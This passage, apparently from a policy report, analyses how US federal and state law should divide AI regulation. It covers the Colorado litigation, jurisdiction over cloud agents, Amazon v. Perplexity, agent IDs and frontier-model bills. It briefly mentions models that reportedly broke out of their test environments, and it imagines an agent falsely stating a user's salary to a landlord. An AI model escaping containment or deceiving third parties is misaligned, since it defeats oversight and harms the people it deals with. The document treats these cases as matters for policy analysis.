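The Justice Department moved to join the suit on April 24, but it raised only an equal protection claim. It argued that companies would have to discriminate by race or sex to avoid unequal results, and it objected to an exemption for systems that companies use only to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. These arguments have little to do with which level of government should regulate AI, because if they are correct, a national law with the same terms would also be unconstitutional.

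Three days later a federal magistrate judge, Cyrus Chung, barred the state from enforcing the law until 14 days after a ruling on X.AI's request for an injunction, according to NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado’s New AI Law* (2026). The state had agreed to the pause, and LawFuel describes the order as granting a joint request from the parties. Chung did not decide whether the law was constitutional. The Washington Legal Foundation's article called the order the task force's first win, though Cooper and colleagues noted that the department's announcement didn't mention the task force.

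Legislators then replaced the law with SB 26-189, which passed the House 57–6 and the Senate 34–1. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14. The new law drops the high-risk framework and regulates automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, mostly through notices, documentation and consumer rights. It was to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless X.AI's challenge delayed it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

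The lawsuit probably sped up the repeal but didn't cause it alone. Polis had complained about a patchwork of state laws, and the legislature had already delayed the act. A working group he convened in late 2025 had recommended the narrower approach, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. Federal officials kept using the old law as an example. A federal proposal named it in July, two months after Colorado had repealed it, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

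### No Commerce Clause ruling yet

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have upheld or struck down a state AI law under the Dormant Commerce Clause. Judges have decided the best-known cases on other grounds:

- **Colorado.** The parties agreed to pause enforcement, and the legislature then repealed the law.
- **Minnesota's ban on nude images.** On September 4 Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law while X.AI's suit continued. He found that the company had waited too long and hadn't shown that serious harm was imminent. The main dispute is about free speech, which he left undecided, and X.AI has appealed.
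- **Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes.** An appeals court left the law in force because a state legislator had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).
- **California's law on training data.** A trial court refused to block a requirement that developers publish information about the data they used. X.AI had argued that the law took its trade secrets, compelled speech and was too vague. Its appeal was pending in April.

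A federal judge in Montana ruled that the state couldn't enforce its law on AI-generated images against a former legislator and his political committee (O'Neil, 2026, *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit*). The dispute was over a political mailer, and the usual objection to regulating those is free speech.

In August the Justice Department raised the patchwork argument in Minnesota, filing a statement that warned differing state rules could hamper the industry, according to Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI’s Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban*. The department did not ask Frank to block the law. A company that can switch off a feature in one state would also have a weak Commerce Clause claim.

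### Ordinary state authority or one state's policy for everyone?

Defenders of state laws think regulating a service sold nationwide is within a state's ordinary authority. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that states have often acted first on new products, and that Congress can replace their rules if the country needs a single standard. It also argues that differences between states are a normal result of federalism and not in themselves a constitutional injury. A company challenging a law would have to show that it actually makes the company's service unworkable or much more expensive elsewhere.

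Perault and Ramaswamy accept that states can punish fraud and discrimination inside their borders, even when the offender uses AI. They object to state laws on how developers build and test models. A large company can hire lawyers and perhaps train an extra model, but a startup may have neither the money nor customers who can pay higher prices. They cite research finding that small companies' profits fell 12% after Europe's privacy law took effect, compared with less than 5% for large ones.

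Each side overstates its case. The Harvard essay says that state AI laws generally don't require the same design nationwide, which is true of a disclosure notice but might not be true of a rule about training. Perault and Ramaswamy say that Colorado's original act had no provision limiting it to conduct or sales in the state, but it protected Colorado residents and applied only to developers and deployers doing business there.

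For open-weight models, a state can avoid much of the problem by regulating whoever offers the service to its residents. If a company in Cleveland downloads a model and uses it to screen tenants, Ohio can require that company to test it. The testing might be worse, because the company may know less about the model than its developer does. But Ohio wouldn't have to tell a developer in Seattle how to train a model that people in the other 49 states also use.

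## Where does a cloud agent act, and whose rules reach it?

A cloud agent acts in several places at once. Legislatures and courts have attached different rules to different actions, such as making a contract or moving money, but no American law designates one place as the agent's legal location.

Suppose a woman in Columbus, Ohio, asks an agent to rent her a flat in Berlin. A California company built the agent, which runs on servers in Virginia. The agent finds a flat for €1,000 a month, messages the landlord and pays a deposit of €3,000, the most German law allows at that rent. Separability doesn't help much here, because a separate version of the agent for Ohio users would still act on a landlord in Germany.

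### Five possible locations

The errand could go wrong in at least two ways. The listing might be fake, so that the user loses her €3,000. Or the agent might tell a real landlord that she earns twice her actual salary, and he might lose several months' rent when she can't pay. Five tests could decide where the agent acted:

| Test | Fake listing | False salary |
|---|---|---|
| Where the user is | Ohio | Ohio |
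| Where the developer is | California | California |
| Where the server is | Virginia | Virginia |
| Where the thing acted on is | Nowhere, since there is no flat | Germany |
| Where the person harmed is | Ohio | Germany |

The user's location is easy to establish because the company has her billing address. Using it to decide whose rules apply makes sense for rules that protect her, but Ohio has little reason to protect a landlord in Berlin. A strict Ohio rule on what agents may tell landlords would cost Ohioans money and mostly benefit people elsewhere.

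The developer's location gives one government authority over the whole product. California, for example, can inspect the offices of a company based there and order changes that apply to every customer. But the company can move, and most of the people its agent deals with can't vote in California.

The third place, the server, has the weakest claim of the five, for reasons that take longer to explain.

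The location of the thing an agent acts on is a good guide to whose rules apply when that thing is a flat, which can't move. It is a weaker guide for a website, since a Berlin flat might appear on a site that an Irish company runs from servers in the Netherlands. An agent that buys software may not act on anything with a fixed location.

The location of the person harmed fits the purpose of most safety rules best, but nobody knows that location until the harm has happened. A court can therefore use it when awarding damages, but a company can't use it to decide in advance whose license to get. Complying with the law of every place where its agent might hurt someone would mean following the laws of nearly every jurisdiction in the world.

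### Why the server is the weakest test

If Virginia passed a strict law on agents that run there, the company could send the same work to a data center in Oregon, and neither the user nor the landlord would notice a difference. Cloud companies already shift work between data centers to balance the load. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that even one conversation can move between chips in different parts of the world.

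Courts ran into this problem with email. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that an American warrant couldn't reach messages that Microsoft stored in Dublin. In a similar dispute the next year, Google explained that its system moved data automatically, so a file could change countries between the day investigators asked for a warrant and the day they served it. In 2018 Congress passed a law requiring American providers to hand over data they control, wherever they store it.

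Server location still matters for some purposes. Police in Virginia can seize the servers, and some countries require companies to store certain data within their borders. But these powers apply to the servers or the data, not to what the agent did in Berlin.

### Electronic agents in a 1999 law

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999, already covers software that makes contracts. Every state except New York has adopted it, and New York has its own statute on electronic signatures. UETA defines an electronic agent as a program that a person uses to start or answer an electronic transaction without human review. Two such programs can form a binding contract even if no human was aware of their actions, and so can a program and a person. The drafters anticipated in their comments that AI might one day let programs act autonomously, and they left courts free to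 interpret the definition accordingly.

Under UETA, the Ohio user couldn't escape a contract merely because she never saw the messages. The act is less clear about instructions the agent ignored. If she had told the agent to spend no more than €800 a month, a court would have to decide from the circumstances and ordinary contract law whether she was bound at €1,000.

UETA also lets someone who makes an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent cancel the result, if the program gave no chance to correct the error and the person acts promptly. A landlord who typed €100 instead of €1,000 might be able to cancel. The rule would not help the user if her own agent misread the rent, because it protects people only when they deal with someone else's agent.

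Unless the parties agree otherwise, the act also treats a message as sent from the sender's place of business and received at the recipient's, wherever the computers are. If either has no place of business, their home is used instead. The agent's message to the landlord therefore counts as sent from Ohio and received in Berlin, even though the computers are in Virginia.

UETA doesn't decide the whole case. Under European rules, German law governs a one-year lease of a German flat, including whether an agent's messages are enough to create it. UETA also doesn't settle who pays when an agent causes harm outside a contract. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents, although ordinary negligence and fraud law still applies.

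### Which court, and which state's law

An American court can hear a case against a distant defendant only if the defendant has enough contact with the court's state, a rule the Supreme Court set out in *International Shoe v. Washington* (1945). If the agent loses the user's deposit, she can probably meet this test in Ohio, since the company sells subscriptions there. The Court reasoned similarly in 2021, when it let residents of Montana and Minnesota sue Ford in their home states over crashes there, although Ford had first sold the cars in other states.

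Suing the landlord in Ohio would be much harder. In *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), the Court held that a plaintiff's own ties to a state aren't enough. A Berliner who answered one message has hardly any ties to Ohio and may not know that the user lives there. In 2025 a federal appeals court let a Californian sue Shopify, a Canadian company, in California over tracking software on his phone, partly because Shopify allegedly knew where the phone was. An agent that doesn't reveal its user's location may therefore make it harder for her to sue at home.

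The court then has to decide which state's law applies. The company's terms probably select California's, and they may send disputes to private arbitration. Courts in most states honor a contract's choice of law unless the chosen state has no real connection to the deal, or its law would defeat a fundamental policy of a state with a much stronger interest. The Ohio user might therefore keep an important protection under Ohio's consumer law. The landlord never accepted the company's terms, so they don't limit his claims.

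### Moving the deposit

Nearly every state licenses companies that transmit money, and the customer's location determines which state's license a company needs. For online requests, a model act that state regulators published in 2021 lets the company determine that location from the customer's home address. If the agent's developer takes €3,000 from a user in Ohio and sends it to Berlin, the developer needs an Ohio license. If the agent only instructs the user's bank or a licensed payment company to send the money, the developer probably doesn't need one.

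Ohio can therefore oversee a payment to Germany without knowing which server arranged it. The system works because most money passes through a fairly small number of regulated companies, and because federal law makes it a crime to run a money transmission business without a required state license. But a payment company that serves the whole country may need almost fifty licenses, each with its own fees and paperwork, which is why regulators wrote the model act.

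### One rule without a federal law

UETA came from the Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers and officials appointed by the states, which has drafted model laws since 1892. Each state legislature decides whether to adopt them. If enough adopt one, companies face the same text across the country without Congress passing a law.

States can take a long time to adopt a uniform law. Illinois didn't adopt the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) until 2021, 22 years after the Uniform Law Commission finished it. In the meantime, Congress passed the E-SIGN Act of 2000, which makes electronic contracts valid nationwide but lets a state replace most of its main provisions by adopting UETA's official text. This gave states a reason to adopt that text without changes.

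The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, another uniform law from 1999, covered software licenses. For many online deals in which the parties had not chosen a governing law, it applied the law of the seller's state. Only Virginia and Maryland adopted it. Critics thought it favored software companies, and a few states, including Iowa, passed "bomb shelter" laws to protect their residents from it.

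The two acts differed in what states had at stake. States have little reason to disagree about whether an electronic signature counts, but a rule that favors sellers helps states with many software companies and hurts the others. States should find it fairly easy to agree on a uniform law about whether an agent can make a contract, and such a law largely exists. Agreeing on who pays when an agent deceives a landlord would be harder, since California has many developers and Ohio mostly has users.

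US uniform state laws do not bind Germany. The UN's trade law commission adopted a model law on automated contracting in 2024, which countries can enact much as US states enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA).

### Amazon v. Perplexity

In the best-known lawsuit about agents, two American companies, Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, disagree about who was acting. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop on Amazon for the user. Amazon sued in November 2025, complaining that Comet failed to disclose when it was shopping for a real person. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) describes the claim as computer fraud.

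The details of how Comet works decided the appeal. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, sets out the steps:

1. The browser, running on the user's computer, requests a page from Amazon.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions, such as which button to click.
4. The browser carries them out on the user's computer.

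Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, but in March 2026 a trial judge barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon accounts. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, paused that order within days and overturned it on August 4. The federal hacking law punishes whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. The appeals judges held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", so it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers. They also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary users criminals.

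The ruling is narrow. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws and noted that Amazon can still set terms for its own users.

The Ohio user's agent works differently, because the servers in Virginia would contact the rental site themselves. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, suggests that agents face more legal risk when their traffic doesn't pass through the user's computer. If that is right, a developer could reduce its risk by routing the same clicks through the user's laptop. The rental site would receive the same requests and the landlord the same messages, so this distinction has much the same weakness as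 the server test. The Ninth Circuit's decisions also don't bind federal courts in Ohio or Virginia.

On September 10, the appeals court again refused to block Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The case is therefore back before the trial court, and the main contract questions are undecided.

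Amazon had also begun blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, the evening before. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see passwords. Amazon has a commercial interest in blocking agents too, since they skip the personalized pages it shows shoppers.

### No border to stop at

A driverless truck from Fort Worth to Phoenix enters New Mexico once, on a highway the state knows trucks use. Officers can stop it at a port of entry, check its weight and brakes, and keep it off the road if it is unsafe. The truck is in only one state at a time, whereas copies of a cloud agent can run in several at once.

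The agent's task might involve ten jurisdictions within a few minutes. The user is in Ohio, the developer in California and the servers in Virginia, with a backup in Oregon. A payment company in New York handles the deposit. The rental site belongs to an Irish company with servers in the Netherlands. The flat is in Germany, but the landlord lives in Spain and banks in Austria. No official in any of these places sees the agent act, and the money has moved before any of them hears about a problem.

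States also can't easily divide the work as they do with trucks. The fuel-tax agreement relies on miles, which every state accepts as the measure of a truck's road use, but agents have no comparable unit. Counting computing time would assign nearly all of the errand to Virginia, while counting money received would assign it to Austria.

Records can replace some of what an inspection provides. But the developer, the rental site and the payment company each log only part of the errand, and an Ohio investigator might need help from several governments to put the parts together. The nearest thing to a checkpoint is a website's decision whether to let agents in, as Amazon's treatment of Muse shows. Websites make that decision for their own reasons, which may have little to do with public safety.

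### A license plate for agents

Several proposals would make agents traceable instead of trying to stop them at a border. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare the idea to license plates, which connect a car to a person through a registry. Their version has two parts:

- **Identity binding** checks who a person or company is and links that identity to an agent or its actions.
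- **An agent ID** is a unique identifier for one running copy of an agent, set up for a particular user. It can also carry information such as safety certificates.

In the Ohio example, the agent's message to the landlord would carry an ID, but he wouldn't necessarily see the user's name. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it to him if he had a good reason, such as a lawsuit, much as the police can look up a driver from a license plate but most people can't. If the agent created helpers to contact several landlords, the ID could link them all to the original agent.

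Existing technology does this only partly. An internet address can change, and many users may share one. A login token identifies the agent to one service, so the rental site and the payment company couldn't use it to tell that they were dealing with the same agent.

An earlier proposal, *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), recommends trying IDs first where AI makes payments or contacts real people, and the Berlin errand involves both. Services could limit how fast agents without an ID can act, but should still let them in.

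Other writers want the registry to record more. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes linking each agent to a legally responsible person and to the documents that define its authority. A landlord could then check whether the user had authorized a rent of €1,000. Arbel and colleagues would go further and create the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. None of its actions would have legal effect without a digital certificate. They don't expect voluntary adoption to be enough, so they discuss legal mandates.

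License plates work partly because the police can pull over a car that doesn't have one. Police have no equivalent way to stop an AI agent, so an agent's ID matters only if websites, banks and other services refuse or restrict agents without one. Someone who wants to commit fraud can download an open-weight model and run an agent with no ID. If most rental sites accept that agent anyway, registration will burden only honest users.

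Copying also makes agents hard to identify. Two cars with the same license plate are evidence of a crime, but a company can run thousands of identical agents at once, and Otsuka and colleagues think nobody can enforce unique identities without tying each copy to particular hardware. They cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys. Current login standards can show that a user authorized an agent, but they can't reliably show that the agent then authorized a second one, which authorized a third.

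An ID also can't show that an agent will behave well, since the same model can respond differently to the same request. Certificates could help, but only if the certifier is competent. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, often without checking them. One study found that the sites it certified were less trustworthy than sites it hadn't certified. IDs carry risks for users too, because thieves can steal them and a leaked log could show everything a person's agent did. A whistleblower might have good reason to use an agent that nobody can trace.

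Even a perfect ID would only identify whom to pursue, and the landlord would still need a court and a law. If the agent lied about the user's salary, the landlord could sue her in Germany, where the flat is. If he won, he would have to ask an Ohio court to enforce the judgment, which should be fairly routine under Ohio's version of a uniform act on foreign money judgments. A claim against the California developer would be harder, because he would have to show that the company, and not just its customer, was responsible for the lie.

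## How should national law divide AI rules with the states?

In the United States, Congress could settle most disputes over whose AI rules apply. It could override state AI laws, set minimum standards that states may exceed, or give states and federal agencies different jobs. As of early December 2026, it had passed no general AI law, but it has faced the same choice with several earlier industries.

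### How Congress divided earlier industries

In the 1950s military and civilian aircraft flew under separate rules, and several crashed into each other. Fu and Phillips-Robins recount that Congress responded in 1958 by putting the airspace under a single federal agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration. In 1978 Congress gave up most federal control of airfares and barred states from regulating airline prices, routes or services.

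Congress handled food labels differently. By the late 1980s many states were considering labeling bills, and manufacturers that sold the same products everywhere asked Congress for one rule. State officials feared that a federal rule would be weak and that nobody nearby would enforce it. Congress addressed both concerns with strict rules that states could enforce but not change.

California set the country's first limits on car exhaust in the early 1960s because of the smog over Los Angeles. Carmakers argued that California was a special case, and asked for national standards only when states such as New York and Pennsylvania began considering limits of their own. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own limits on new cars but let California apply for a waiver. Since 1977 other states have been able to copy California's standards, so carmakers face at most two sets. But the arrangement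 depends on federal consent. In 2025 Congress revoked three of California's waivers, and the state sued.

Vermont passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a law that barred such state rules and set a much weaker national one. No other state had a labeling law in force, but Connecticut and Maine had passed laws that would take effect once enough other states joined them, and about half the states had proposals pending. Most experts thought that modified food carried no extra risk, so Vermont's rule was hard to defend on its merits.

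Fu and Phillips-Robins find three main motives in this history:

- to stop conflicting state laws from splitting up a national industry, as with food labels and car exhaust;
- to stop one unusual state from setting policy for everyone, as with Vermont;
- to use expertise that the federal government is best placed to build, as with drugs, nuclear power and national security.

In their view, an unusual state rule isn't enough reason for Congress to act. The rule must also be bad and have a real chance of becoming the national standard. In 2025 they thought only Colorado's AI Act came close to meeting these conditions, and Colorado has since replaced it.

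When Congress has displaced state laws, it has usually replaced them with a federal rule. The 1978 airline law comes closest to an exception, since it was meant to leave fares to the market. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't simply order states not to legislate, and that a valid preemption law must regulate private companies or people. The Court thought the airline law passed this test because it gave airlines a federal right to set their own fares.

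Companies that ask for preemption may also regret getting it. Critics accuse the federal drug and nuclear regulators of slowing innovation more than safety requires, and when there is only one regulator, a company can't turn to another.

### What three states require of frontier developers

California passed SB 53 in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (AISMA) followed. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three. All three apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They are meant to prevent catastrophes, defined roughly as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage.

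Each law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how the company measures and reduces catastrophic risks. Developers must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* sets these laws beside a federal draft from June 2026:

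| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE | Illinois AISMA | June 2026 federal draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a report with each new frontier model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yes | Yes, by federally licensed auditors |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation per day |

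California and the federal draft shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

If a developer discovers that somebody has stolen a model's weights, and nobody is in immediate danger, it has 72 hours to tell New York and Illinois and 15 days to tell California. Reporting to all three within 72 hours meets every deadline. One framework and one report per model will also meet most of the three states' requirements. The Illinois audit is an extra expense, but it doesn't conflict with the other two laws.

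The complaint about a patchwork is therefore weak for these laws, which have a small F in the ten-place model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, although the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

The duties are easy to reconcile partly because they require little. Under SB 53, a company can comply by covering the required topics in general terms. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) cites xAI, whose framework he considers bare-bones compared with its competitors'. State laws could conflict in more ways if they required particular tests or safety levels.

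In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate passed a requirement that independent evaluators test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The requirement is part of an economic development bill whose House version has no AI provisions (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). The two chambers have until January 5 to agree. If the requirement becomes law, one state will require paperwork from developers and Massachusetts will require outsiders to test their models. Developers could comply with both, but that could become harder if another state adopted a different list of tests.

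### From the moratorium to the Great American AI Act

The first serious attempt to override state AI laws would have replaced them with almost nothing. In 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium to the budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that restrict AI models or automated decisions, but not laws that make AI easier to adopt. Senate rules keep unrelated policy out of budget bills, so the Commerce Committee made the moratorium a condition of federal broadband money, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported. Senators then considered a five-year version, but in July they voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

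In early 2026 the White House proposed a narrower framework to Congress. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, it would bar states from regulating AI development because development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon". States would keep their general laws, such as those on fraud and consumer protection, and their authority over the areas that the December 2025 executive order had set aside for them.

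Two House members drafted a bill that combines this idea with federal duties for AI developers. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had favored more oversight of AI. In June they released a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), which would require large frontier developers to publish frameworks, report incidents and undergo an audit every six months. In exchange, no state or city could enforce "any law or regulation specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The audits and the ban on state laws would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

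### Where development ends and deployment begins

The June draft defines development as what a developer does with a model before deployment. This includes:

- choosing the goals of training or of fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model;
- carrying out the training, or substantially changing the model in some other way;
- testing the model before release and deciding whether it is safe or capable enough.

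Deployment begins when the developer makes the model available for others to use, copy or build into software. States could still regulate anything that happens from then on, and they would keep their general laws and ordinary injury claims.

The ban covers all AI models, including those far below the frontier. A hospital that fine-tunes an existing model on its own records would count as the developer of the new version, so the ban might also block a state law on how hospitals fine-tune models.

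Some existing laws are easy to sort. New York City's Local Law 144 would almost certainly survive, because it regulates how employers use a tool, and they can comply without changing how the model is trained. DLA Piper's *US Federal* expects laws on companion chatbots to survive for a similar reason.

The draft federal law would probably preempt California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. California could argue that AB 2013 regulates the sale of a product, since it covers only systems available to Californians. But the required information is about training, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office believes the draft would preempt AB 2013.

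Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act is harder to classify. It regulates companies that operate chatbots, which sounds like regulating deployment, but Bullock thinks companies could realistically comply with some child-safety rules like these only by changing a model's training. The outcome depends on whether courts look at the state law's wording or its effect. No earlier federal statute has used the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts have no direct precedent.

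Bullock expects courts to judge a state law by its effect. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), California had banned the sale of meat from pigs too weak to walk, and federal law barred states from adding rules for slaughterhouses. The Supreme Court struck down the sales ban as applied to federally inspected slaughterhouses because it effectively regulated how they operated. Otherwise, any state could have avoided the federal law by writing its slaughterhouse rules as sales bans.

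Under this reasoning, the outcome for Idaho's law depends on how a company can comply. If a chatbot company can add a filter or change the model's instructions, the state is regulating a service, but if only fine-tuning will work, the state is in effect regulating development. The answer could differ between two companies under the same law, and a new filtering technique could change it for both.

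New York's 72-hour reporting deadline raises a similar problem. If thieves take the weights of a model still in training, a duty to report the theft looks like a rule on development. If the developer has already released the model, New York could argue that the theft is a post-deployment matter and that its shorter deadline still applies.

### The FRONTIER Act drops its ceiling

On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which kept the June draft's rules for frontier developers but dropped its broad ban on state development laws. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, the bill would take precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. States would generally keep control over how people deploy and use AI. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen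 Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) shows that the sponsors still wanted a single national standard on the subjects the bill covered. One sponsor, California Democrat Scott Peters, contrasted that standard with a "fifty-state patchwork".

By December, Trahan had a revised version of the FRONTIER Act that does not preempt stronger state laws, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. In under five months, the bill had therefore gone from capping state requirements on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures to setting a minimum that states can exceed. The revised bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, but it contains no binding federal safety standards.

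Two other bills have a similar structure and also leave stronger state laws alone:

- The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced on December 3, would require federal approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm others. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

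Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat and one of the SAFE AI Act's three sponsors, called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

None of the three bills includes preemption, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Recent incidents, such as the models Jacobs and others cite that broke out of their test environments, may have contributed. But preemption still has support. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws.

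Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated a draft bill that would preempt some state laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. Anthropic has defended its proposals as sensible policies that Congress should adopt. A weak federal rule does more damage if it also displaces stronger state rules, so the federal standard and the preemption clause in such a bill need to be judged together.

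### Six designs and one deadline

Suppose Congress adopts a 15-day deadline for incident reports, and New York wants to keep its 72 hours. The result depends on the design of the federal law:

| Design | Example | Can New York keep 72 hours? | Deadlines a developer could face | Who can act if 15 days is too slow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | Labels on modified food | No | One | The federal government |
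| Floor | SAFE AI Act draft | Yes | Up to 51, but the shortest satisfies all | Any state, for itself |
| Development/deployment split | June 2026 draft | Perhaps, for released models | One before release, up to 51 after | States, for released models |
| Temporary freeze | 2025 moratorium | Not until the freeze ends | One, or none if no federal rule replaces state laws | The federal government, then states |
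| State waiver | Car exhaust | Only with a waiver, or by copying the state that has one | Two | The waiver state, with federal consent |
| Federal rule with state enforcement | Food labels | No, but it can sue a company that takes 16 days | One | The federal government |

Congress can combine these designs, as the June draft did with a split between development and deployment, a three-year limit, and a role for states in enforcement. A state attorney general who opted in would receive the audit reports and could sue for the federal fines. The state would have to notify the US Attorney General and couldn't start a case over violations that a federal case already covered. This would add enforcers without adding rules, which would help if a federal agency neglected its job. New York's experience with its hiring law suggests that many states would struggle to enforce the federal rules, but the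 arrangement could still work if one capable state sued.

A floor works well for deadlines because a company that meets the strictest one has met them all. It works badly for rules that conflict, such as the Ohio and Michigan fairness standards imagined earlier. A ceiling or a waiver would resolve such conflicts, at least for training. This is a reason to choose the design separately for each kind of duty, with a floor for disclosure and perhaps a ceiling for training methods once there is a federal standard to enforce.

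A waiver for California would make some sense, since many of the leading developers are there and the state already has a frontier law. One state could test stricter rules, and developers would face only two sets of rules, federal and Californian. But California would need federal consent, and the history of the exhaust waivers shows that Congress can withdraw it. By contrast, the trucking statute lets a state enforce a stricter safety rule until the federal agency makes a finding against it. That approach would protect state AI laws better, though companies would face more rulebooks in the meantime.

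### Industry's case for one national rule

The best argument for uniform national rules concerns laws that states haven't passed yet. Because a developer sells the same model everywhere, a state rule on training affects everyone who uses it. If fifty legislatures can each set binding requirements, the developer has to meet the strictest one, even if most of the country would reject it. The developer may already have trained the model by the time the conflict is obvious.

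Fu and Phillips-Robins give this argument some support. Congress has had its best chance to act when conflicting laws were beginning to multiply but had not yet become entrenched. They also think Congress can respond quickly if a state goes too far, as it did with Vermont. But Congress has been trying to pass a national law on driverless vehicles since 2017 and hasn't managed it, so a developer could reasonably doubt that Congress would override a bad state law within a month.

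Some calls for uniform rules are really calls for lighter ones. The June draft offered a single national framework, yet the trade group NetChoice objected that the draft's audit and data-sharing requirements could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. That objection may be right, but it would apply equally to national and state audits.

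### The states' case for acting first

Three states have passed frontier AI laws, while Congress has passed none. Bullock found that federal drafters copied parts of the June draft's transparency section almost word for word from California's SB 53. Without that law, Congress would have had less to work from and no record of how companies responded.

State laws also cover subjects that a frontier bill leaves out. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The June draft did badly by that test. Texas prohibits developing AI systems with the intent to produce child sexual abuse material, and Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly preempt that law. The draft's frontier rules would not have replaced that protection.

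The case for state oversight is weakest on enforcement. Illinois requires audits but gives no agency explicit power to write rules for them, and each developer pays its own auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being lenient, since a strict one would lose customers. New York's financial regulator can write some rules under the RAISE Act, but it has limited means to supervise software companies in California. States have shown that they can write a good transparency law, but evaluating a frontier model is a much larger task.

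### Federal capacity with narrow preemption

Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, takes a position between those two. He thinks advanced AI may create severe national security risks within ten years, and possibly within two. If it does, he argues, the federal government will have to do most of the regulating, because it is responsible for national security and has far more money and expertise than any state. Building that expertise in an agency takes more than a few months, so he thinks Congress should start now.

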